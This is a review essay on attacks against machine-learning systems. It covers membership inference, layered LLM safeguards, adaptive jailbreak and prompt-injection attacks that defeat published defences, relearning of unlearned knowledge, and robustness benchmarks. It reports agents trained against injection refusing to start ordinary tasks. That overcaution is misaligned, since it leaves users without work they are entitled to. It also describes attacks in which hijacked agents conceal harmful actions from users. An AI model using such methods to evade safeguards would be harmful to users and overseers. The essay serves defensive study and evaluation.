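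When models were trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for one model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from a random choice. The attack was stronger when models were trained on the same text more than once. Training a model twice on half as much text raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, and ten passes raised another model's to 0.797.

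Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment so far, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, covering 50 billion tokens, with a few documents swapped in. To select these, they paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. The developer's own model had trained on the same text in the same order, apart from the swapped documents, so comparing the two models isolated the effect of the insertions almost perfectly.

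Even with this ideal comparison, which no real attacker would have, the main attack had an AUC of 0.767 on documents inserted once and found only 3.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Attacks without any comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of guessing. However, a refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document raised the share found from 3.8% to 31.4%. A realistic substitute for the ideal comparison, a model trained by the same recipe with the data in a different order, kept 92% of the AUC's advantage over guessing.

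The early reports of successful attacks on language models were exaggerated, and a typical document that a model trained on once is hard to identify as training data. But a developer who publishes the full training recipe makes attacks considerably easier.

### What the average leaves out

An attack can have low average success and still expose a few people almost completely, as LiRA's results on CIFAR-10 showed. Wang and colleagues, whose own attacks all failed, agree that confidently identifying even a small fraction of the training data is a serious privacy risk.

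Repetition is one thing that makes a document easier to detect in a language model's training data. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times. Somewhere between four and eight copies, the attack began to find most of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Someone whose details appear on many web pages may therefore be much more exposed than someone mentioned once.

Evidence also accumulates across documents. In the same experiment, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that the attacks work on language models only when they combine many documents. This matters more for a publisher with thousands of articles than for a person with one medical record.

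Membership scores are also a poor guide to whether a model will repeat someone's private text. They can miss leaks of near-copies. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each of a set of training documents with a random one, and the attacks almost never classified the altered documents as members. That is correct by the strict definition, but a document that reveals a product's launch date is just as sensitive with one word changed. The scores can also flag texts that a model is very unlikely to repeat. Hayes and colleagues could not get a model to reproduce any of the texts that LiRA had correctly identified as members, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

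### When membership inference is a threat

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) extended the criticism to classifiers, where the attacks have a much better record. It reviewed 13 influential attacks, which researchers had tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, against five conditions for a real threat.

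| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The data cover a whole population, the secret detail is unique to the person, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered its population |
| No overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points higher than on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best published | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
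| Reliability | At least 95% of flagged records are members when only 10% of candidates are | 16 of 61 |
| Cost | The attacker trains at most one extra model and needs only modest further computing | 5 of the 13 attacks |

No attack met the last four conditions together on any dataset. The reliability condition corrects for a common habit of testing on equal numbers of members and non-members. If a share $p$ of the candidates are members, the share of flagged records that really are members is

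$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

One membership inference attack on a photo classifier found 7.3% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision falls from 98.6% when half the candidates are members to 89.0% when a tenth of them are. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in realistic conditions, that the accuracy lost to differential privacy is often unjustified, and that regulators may be overestimating the danger.

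The correction for realistic numbers and the complaint about overfitted models are both sound, but the overall conclusion is less convincing. Most combinations failed because researchers had tested the attack on an overfitted or outdated model, which doesn't show that the attack would fail on a better one. LiRA on CIFAR-10 passed the tests for overfitting and reliability. It failed because the target model was 90% accurate, when the best networks reach 99.5%, and because the attack needs dozens of extra models. The review treats training two or more extra models as too much computation, whatever their size, although a small image classifier takes little compute to train.

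The disclosure condition is stricter still. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can be certain of someone's secret only if the training data cover everyone, in which case membership is already known. By this reasoning, hardly any attack could count as a threat. But they acknowledge that membership itself can be the secret, as with a model trained on patients in an addiction programme. An employer might act on learning that someone was 89% likely to be in that programme.

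The review recommends measures against overfitting, and protections aimed at risky features of the data, instead of differential privacy. Measures against overfitting lower the average risk, but they protect the most exposed people less reliably. RelaxLoss, for example, failed to protect mislabelled images.

### What real attackers do

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, makes a similar argument about attacks that cause a model to give wrong answers. Someone who wants to get a fraudulent web page past a filter has no reason to use advanced mathematics if a cruder trick works. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for instance, learned from its conversations, and ordinary Twitter users taught it to post racist messages.

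Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when a robust model is worth having. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust one is less accurate by $z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as without one. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

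$$z = A \times p$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. Robust image classifiers usually lose much more than one percentage point of accuracy. They can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train, which the formula leaves out. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies not to build robust models and to look first for protection elsewhere in the system. For example, if an attacker might tamper with training data, the company can sign the data cryptographically.

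The answer changes when attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes, as Raff and colleagues recognise. A borrower who gets a loan through an honest error may repay it, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the same formula, weighted for that difference, allows the robust model to be up to 8.7 percentage points less accurate and still be preferable. Robust CIFAR-10 networks fall just within that limit, as they are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of similar design.

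The calculation also treats the number of attacks as fixed. Attackers usually choose the easiest method that works, so gradient attacks are rare partly because simpler ones succeed. If a company blocked the simple methods, or if sophisticated ones became easier to use, $p$ could rise. The argument is a good reason not to make every system robust, but a filter that protects something valuable may not stay safe just because nobody has used a sophisticated attack against it so far.

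### Layers of safeguards

Companies that run language models commonly protect them with several safeguards, such as a filter on requests, a second model that checks answers, and instructions to refuse harmful tasks. On this view, laboratory results that show one safeguard being broken overstate the danger, because a real attacker has to get past all of them.

How much layering helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same inputs. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if their errors are identical. In general, if the filters miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same set of attacks and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

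$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$, both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 then gives $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, so the two filters together miss 5.5% of attacks.

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this overlap for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older public model (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*). They made three attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and adapted the attack to each safeguard. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. The other six each left it between 65% and 75%.

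These six weaker safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Much of this overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered, rather than because the safeguards share a blind spot. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the attack against the model had an average correlation of 0.62. The cause makes little difference to a company estimating the combined protection of its layers, because the failures are still far from independent.

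Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the six weaker safeguards together. If the safeguards failed independently, the attack's success rate would be the product of its separate success rates, about 14%. A more careful prediction was 47%, the share of attempts in which the attack had beaten all six separately. The measured rate was 57%, only about seven points lower than against the strongest of the six alone. In this case, testing the safeguards separately had made the whole system look safer than it was.

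With the strong classifier added, attacks got past the full set of seven safeguards 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the classifier alone. But a different attack method, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the classifier in 19% of attempts. The safeguards also blocked legitimate use, raising the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 8% for the bare model to 83% with all seven. On Llama 2, a more cautious model, none of 300 attacks got past all seven safeguards, but the protected model also refused every harmless request.

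Both models had only 7 billion parameters and were several years old, so the percentages don't carry over to current commercial systems, whose safeguards may be better and work together more effectively. But the experiment does show that a company can't calculate how strong its layers are together by testing each one separately, and has to attack the complete system instead.

Outsiders are badly placed to test the safeguards on commercial systems. A researcher whose request is refused often can't tell which layer of defence produced the refusal, switch that layer off or compute a gradient through it. This secrecy can slow real attackers too. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, McKenzie and colleagues defeated a series of safeguards in 2026 by breaking them one after another, which is harder when nobody outside knows where an attempt failed. But secrecy also makes a lack of successful outside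 attacks weak evidence of security, because a strong system and one that is hard to test can look the same from outside. Unless a company gives independent testers full knowledge of its safeguards, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's account of how well they work.

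## Language models: poor testing or an undefined problem

By the time researchers began defending language models, Carlini and others had published detailed advice on testing defences, but most designers did not follow it. Nobody can say exactly what counts as a harmful answer from a language model either, a problem that image classifiers don't have. Either fact could explain why so many of these defences failed. Designers could fix poor testing by attacking their own defences harder, but if nobody can define the goal, harder attacks will keep breaking defences without ever showing that one is good enough.

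Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences, co-wrote the leading paper for each answer, so the two answers don't come from rival groups of researchers.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Besides prompt injection, defences for language models mostly deal with jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

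*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had usually tested against fixed lists of prompts that had worked on earlier models (static attacks), or had briefly run a general-purpose automatic attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that of image defences a decade earlier.

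They searched for attacks in four ways. The first followed gradients, as image attacks do. This is unreliable for text, which can only change in whole tokens, and they used it against just one defence. Against every defence they used either reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work, or an evolutionary search, in which a language model writes variations on the most promising attacks so far. Finally, more than 500 people tried to break defended systems by hand in a red-teaming competition with $20,000 in prizes.

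| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the automatic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
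| A check that relies on a secret | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Meta SecAlign had let through only 2% of the static attacks in AgentDojo.

Knowing the defence helped the attacker. MELON runs an agent a second time without the user's real request. If the agent takes the same actions again, they must have come from the material it read, and MELON raises an alarm. An attack program beat MELON 76% of the time when given no information about it, and 95% of the time when given a full description.

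The three defences based on training were trained on attacks prepared in advance rather than on new attacks generated throughout training. Nasr and colleagues compare them with early image networks that failed for the same reason.

In a comparison on a subset of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. With image classifiers, by contrast, a designer could run a standard program and expect it to outperform any person.

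Nasr and colleagues followed each designer's own test procedure, so the attack success rates are not comparable, and PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the best of the twelve defences. They also gave the attacker a large budget. The reinforcement learning attack, for example, used 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results give little indication of how much effort a real attacker would need. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

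### How much a static test misses

In June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al.) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven of the same defences. With Qwen3-4B, a small public model, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. That gap of 20.1 percentage points fell to 11.5 with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters.

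The comparison isn't quite fair. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on 40 cases that they had selected as vulnerable. Easier cases would raise the adaptive attacks' success rate even if the attacks were no better. On the other hand, the adaptive attacks may have been much weaker than they could have been. They succeeded at most 50% of the time against MELON and Meta SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues beat 95% and 96% of the time in a different set-up.

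He and colleagues attribute the gap to a mistake that the defences share. Each one checks whether text looks or behaves like a known attack, without checking whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for. An attacker can therefore reword the same demand until it no longer resembles a known attack. The designers could have found this weakness by attacking their own defences.

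All this supports poor testing as an explanation for the false claims, but it doesn't show why nobody had a sound defence to offer in place of the twelve.

### What nobody has defined

For an image classifier, an attack succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel has changed by more than a set limit. A program can check both conditions. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no equivalent of either.

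Without a definition of harm, tests can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. If any harmful text in the output counts as a success, an attacker can succeed by asking the model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker supplied, and gain nothing. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into harmless questions and combine the answers to get the dangerous information, even though each answer would pass any test of harm.

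The limit on the input is missing for a different reason. Image researchers needed one because changing a picture enough changes the right answer. A recipe for a weapon is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so there is no reason to rule out any prompt. If the model's parameters are public, the attacker can also retrain it or delete parts of it. This is a serious threat because the attacker wants the harmful information and doesn't care if the model gets worse at everything else. The same attack would be trivial against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to give wrong answers.

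Because of these gaps, the two approaches that have worked best for images lack what they require. A certified defence needs a stated set of inputs for its proof to cover, and adversarial training needs a loss for the attacker to maximise. Researchers who attack language models often use a crude goal instead, such as making the model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, but even then the search for an input that achieves it is slow and often fails.

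Companies also change commercial models without announcing it. A researcher who finds that last year's attack no longer works often can't tell whether the company trained the model differently, added a filter or blocked that one prompt.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context, whereas a classifier must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take so many forms that nobody can define what counts as revealing it or test that a model never does.

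### Models as judges

Without a definition of harm, researchers need some other way to decide whether an attack succeeded. In early papers, they searched the model's answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. Most now use another language model to judge the answer. This is circular because the judge has no definition of harm either, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this method goes wrong.

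Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. This makes attacks look stronger than they are. Attackers can also fool the judge. People have trouble judging answers too, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

A less obvious error is to evaluate a defence with a judge that shares its blind spots, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful answers and a filter blocks 90 of them. If the judge is a model similar to the filter, with the same blind spots, it will class the other 10 as harmless. The researchers will report an attack success rate of zero, although 10 harmful answers got through.

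Judges are even less reliable when scoring automatic attacks, which search for whatever raises the score. Nasr and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning program earned high scores in ways that revealed nothing about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate even when the attacker's goal is fairly clear. *INFUSE* (October 2026), a test of prompt injection, found that 19.6% of attacks on agents succeeded when a language model judged them, and 15.4% when fixed rules were used. Neither figure is certain to be right. Fixed rules, for example, can miss a harmful action that nobody wrote a rule for.

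### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Its appeal is that no prompt can extract instructions for making a weapon from a model that doesn't contain them. Unlearning once had an exact definition, which required a model that had unlearned a record to be indistinguishable from one that never trained on it. Some methods achieve this exactly for ordinary classifiers.

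With language models, the aim of unlearning has changed from removing individual records to removing knowledge of a whole subject. A developer may want a model to forget how to make biological weapons but remain good at virology, and nobody can say exactly which knowledge belongs only to the first. Training a second model without the dangerous material, for comparison, usually costs too much.

Researchers commonly test the result with multiple-choice questions on the dangerous subject. With four options, a model that has forgotten everything should score about 25%. A low score can be misleading, though, because the model may still hold the knowledge and merely fail to use it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a stricter test:

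1. Apply the unlearning method to a whole collection of facts.
2. Retrain the model on 80% of those facts.
3. Test it on the other 20%, chosen to have as little as possible in common with the facts used for retraining.

Retraining can't teach the model much about facts left out of the retraining data, so if its score on those facts rises, most of the missing knowledge was probably still there. One version of RMU, a widely used unlearning method, reduced accuracy on cybersecurity questions to 28.0%, close to guessing, but retraining raised it to 50.5%. The paper's own method did much better on biology questions, where accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%. But the subjects differ, and the method's designers ran the test.

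*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same weakness in RMU on another model, Zephyr, which regained 27.8 percentage points after retraining. On three of the four models in that study, the methods that had looked best before retraining allowed the most recovery. Not every recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge, because retraining can also raise scores by repairing general damage from unlearning. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly. *REBEL* (2026) reports that specially evolved prompts can recover knowledge that retraining tests had missed.

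Even without a definition of forgetting, counting correct answers was enough to show that these methods had failed to remove the knowledge. The missing definition matters more when a method passes, because nobody can say which further tests it would have to pass before the subject counted as forgotten.

### Models that resist retraining

A company that publishes a model's parameters can't stop anyone from training it further, and a small amount of training can remove its refusals. Some researchers have tried to build models that resist this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed a method, TAR, and tested it more thoroughly than most defences are tested. It used 26 retraining attacks on the model's biology safeguards and 24 on those for chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. Most of the attacks defeated earlier safeguards, but TAR withstood a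 wide range of them. It was less reliable against attacks that adjust only a small part of the model, and against some that changed the parameters in larger or smaller steps than those used in TAR's training.

Rando and colleagues point out that this attacker is strictly stronger than the one image researchers worried about, because it can change both the input and the model. A tester has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions, with many more settings to get wrong. Qi and colleagues later combined the two kinds of change and broke many of the recent proposals.

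Careless testing contributed to failures here as well. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation, with papers choosing different attacks, threat models and measures of success. It tests 21 public models against the same nine attacks. But TAR's designers ran dozens of attacks and reported where their method was weak, so the size of the space an attacker can search explains its limits better than careless testing does.

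### Are newer models harder to attack?

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues discuss some objections to the claim in their title. One is that the field looks less tidy because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Tiny pixel changes were always a stand-in for what attackers might do. Researchers could have invented a similar exercise for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a short prefix, but mostly chose to study attackers without limits. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real vulnerability is useful even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they want work on narrow, precisely defined problems, where researchers can at least tell whether they are improving.

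Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to break. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of the average attack, but they see hardly any improvement against the strongest one.

Public competitions provide some evidence. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in spring 2025. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, about 3.4%, and every model failed at least once. The organiser, the company Gray Swan, then held a competition on prompt injection alone, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 3.2% succeeded.

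The two percentages are close, but the rules had changed. The later competition allowed only injections, which had worked several times as often as direct attacks in the spring, and it usually required the attacker to hide what had happened from the user. The differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

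Attackers hijacked Opus 4.5 roughly four times as often as the 0.5% success rate suggests. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that its final answer concealed this. Only about a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed the second check. Attackers also succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Someone who can keep trying will find an attack that works, even if only one attempt in 200 succeeds. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

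Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The difference overstates the improvement, because people had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro, so the test of the newer model was static.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on Reflection's new model. By autumn, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against the latest Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether that meant prompt injection was solved. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and attacked four versions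 of the model with the company's separate filters switched off. Teams of AI agents wrote the attacks and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

Three recent public models from other companies resisted only 1% to the end.

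Gemini 4 Argon, the newest Gemini, is far harder to hijack than the others. Its being newer may not be the only reason, because it also isn't a Flash model. It was still hijacked in a third of the scenarios. But when the agents writing the attacks ran on any of the three Flash models, it resisted every scenario for 150 attempts, so a tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect defence.

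Kurakin and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Google's filters on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, the same number that Nasr and colleagues had used. The attack succeeded in six scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. Attacks on most of the 2025 defences had succeeded more than 90% of the time, though those attackers had bigger budgets. Together, these results suggest at least some progress. Low-budget attacks now fail against the best models, and high-budget attacks fail more often than they did. But attacks still succeed in the worst case, which is what Rando and colleagues care about.

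### More training attacks, weaker defence

Developers often strengthen an agent by collecting attacks that work on it and training it to resist them. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that agents trained on a bigger collection were easier to hijack. The report is based on a study by the group behind the June measurement, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*.

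They used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect injections that worked on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the 560 training tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained each model on each collection, either by having it imitate correct behaviour or by reinforcement learning, and tested it against three attacks it had not been trained on. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attacks on 40 test tasks.

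| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, and two of those three differences amount to only one or two tasks. The finding therefore depends heavily on the first row, where the difference is eight tasks. The comparison is between two collections, not between training and no training. Because the collections come from different programs and differ in more than size, it doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection makes an agent worse.

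It does show that a large number of successful attacks does not guarantee a good defence, probably because an attack program that has found one trick keeps rewording it. He and colleagues grouped the attacks by the trick behind them and found that both collections soon stopped adding new tricks. When they rewarded their own attack program for finding new tricks and trained agents on the resulting attacks, the best adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The group's June defence had also kept every adaptive attack below 10%. Both figures come from the designers' own tests.

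An attack's success rate can also be low because the agent does too little to be hijacked. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) found that training against injections can have this effect. An ordinary Mistral model completed 50.5% of 97 AgentDojo tasks, but only 1.0% after training with a method called SecAlign. Nearly half the time, the trained model refused to take the first step, before it had read any outside text that could have contained an attack. Meta SecAlign, a later version, did less damage, and a Llama model trained with it completed 85.6% of the tasks, about as many as an undefended one. The loss can still be large in newer experiments. In the November study, the Llama model trained by imitation was harder to hijack than the other Llama version, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% before training to about 16%.

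### Evidence that could separate the two answers

Prompt injection is the best place to compare the explanations because success can often be defined exactly, for example as the agent sending money to the attacker's account. Rando and colleagues list prompt injection among the areas where success is hard to define, but they also acknowledge that the attacker's goal is often clear and directly measurable.

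In the study of twelve defences, those against prompt injection did not do clearly better than those against jailbreaks, though they should have if undefined harm were the main reason for failure. StruQ's test measured only whether the model would output a certain phrase, which a program can check perfectly, and the attack succeeded every time. The study included just two jailbreak defences and had no common test, so it can't measure how much difference a definition makes, but it does show that a poorly tested defence can fail even when its goal is exact.

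In the scenarios Kurakin and colleagues used, the attacker wants the agent to do something harmless that has nothing to do with the user's request. For instance, the attacker might try to make an agent that is booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure. A program checks whether the agent's action matches the intended one, including the numbers. They chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass by recognising a malicious request and had to ignore instructions from the wrong source. Most of the models failed nearly every time.

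Defences can therefore fail even when harm is well defined. This evidence does not undermine the other half of Rando and colleagues' argument, that nobody can limit the input, because an injection can be any text. Researchers could test how much this matters by running the same attacks on the same defence with and without a strict limit, such as a maximum length for the injected text. If defences became reliable under the limit, the size of the search space would be the main obstacle. Work on images suggests that a limit would only partly help, since researchers there have long had both an exact goal and an exact limit, and their best networks are still far from robust.

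The poor-testing explanation also predicts that defences will last longer if their designers attack them adaptively before publication. The group behind the June and November studies did this with its own defences, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. If such defences withstand stronger attacks from outsiders, neglected testing was most of the problem. If they fail as the earlier twelve did, the main benefit of better testing will have been to find failures sooner.

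Defining the problem seems to matter most for building a defence that works. CaMeL depends on a list of the actions an agent may take. Nobody knows how to write such a list for harmful answers, so a jailbreak defence has no equally exact rule to enforce, however well its designers test it.

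## Whether automatic attacks can make testing reliable

If most defences fail because their designers test them badly, the remedy should be a strong test that takes little compute and no skill to run. Researchers working on image classifiers have had such a test since 2020, and its record helps show how much of the problem is poor testing. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that year and concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but AI agents could not yet read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

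### AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent leaves several choices to the tester, including the size of each step, and a bad choice makes a weak defence look strong. Even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines sometimes got this wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defence, and built one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks, with the same settings for every network:

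1. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps large enough to cross the whole permitted range and checks its progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.
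2. The second is the same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. The third looks for the smallest change that switches the predicted class.
4. The fourth tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so useless gradients cannot stop it.

The second attack needs its own loss because the usual one depends on the softmax. As with defensive distillation, a network with very large logits makes the gradient of the usual loss round to zero. Croce and Hein divided the correct class's lead by another difference between logits:

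$$\text{loss} = -\frac{z_y - m}{a - c}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $m$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $a$ and $c$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a designer cannot hide the gradient by scaling up the logits, whether deliberately or by accident. The loss rises above zero only when the network misclassifies the image.

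AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds. The table shows why it needs more than one. It gives the accuracy under each attack for four CIFAR-10 networks: the one by Mądry and colleagues, k-Winners-Take-All, and two from 2020, one by Tianyu Pang and colleagues and one by Alvin Chan and colleagues.

| Network | Reported | Usual loss | New loss | Smallest change | Random search | All four |
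|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

A tester who used only the first attack on Pang's network would have reported 89.5% accuracy under attack, although the network had no measurable robustness. The third attack did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any image.

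Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a test that used far more computation and restarted its search 180 times. They also ran nine tests on networks with random components, averaging the gradient over 20 runs at each step, and accuracy was lower than reported every time. Several defences presented as the best available were less robust than the network by Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy was only three points lower than reported.

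None of this required studying the individual defences, so a standard program would have caught many of the false claims before publication. AutoAttack's result can also be very close to a network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack. It left 93.96% accuracy on an MNIST network trained for certification, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so no attack within the same limit can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. Few networks come with such a proof, though, and Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences without claiming that it was the strongest possible attack.

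### RobustBench

A good test is of little use if designers can choose whether to run it and how to report the result. An earlier website, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to attack them, but volunteers did so too rarely. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry, at the same limit, independently of the designers. An entry needs a public paper and normally a copy of the trained network. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy any attack has produced. Bunzel calls RobustBench the most widely used standard test of adversarial robustness.

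The leaderboard made results comparable because designers no longer picked the attacks that produced their scores. It also gave people who develop attacks more than 80 networks to download, when they had mostly tried new methods on the same two well-known defences. For the three best CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, additional attacks lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack by at most 0.06 points, so other known attacks seem to add little to AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

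RobustBench achieves part of this reliability by excluding networks whose gradients are zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify. These features resemble the sources of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often just make gradient attacks harder, and that testing them properly requires an attack built by hand. They accept that the rules could bias the leaderboard, since randomness can sometimes improve robustness. RobustBench therefore does not solve the problem of weak testing for the defences it excludes.

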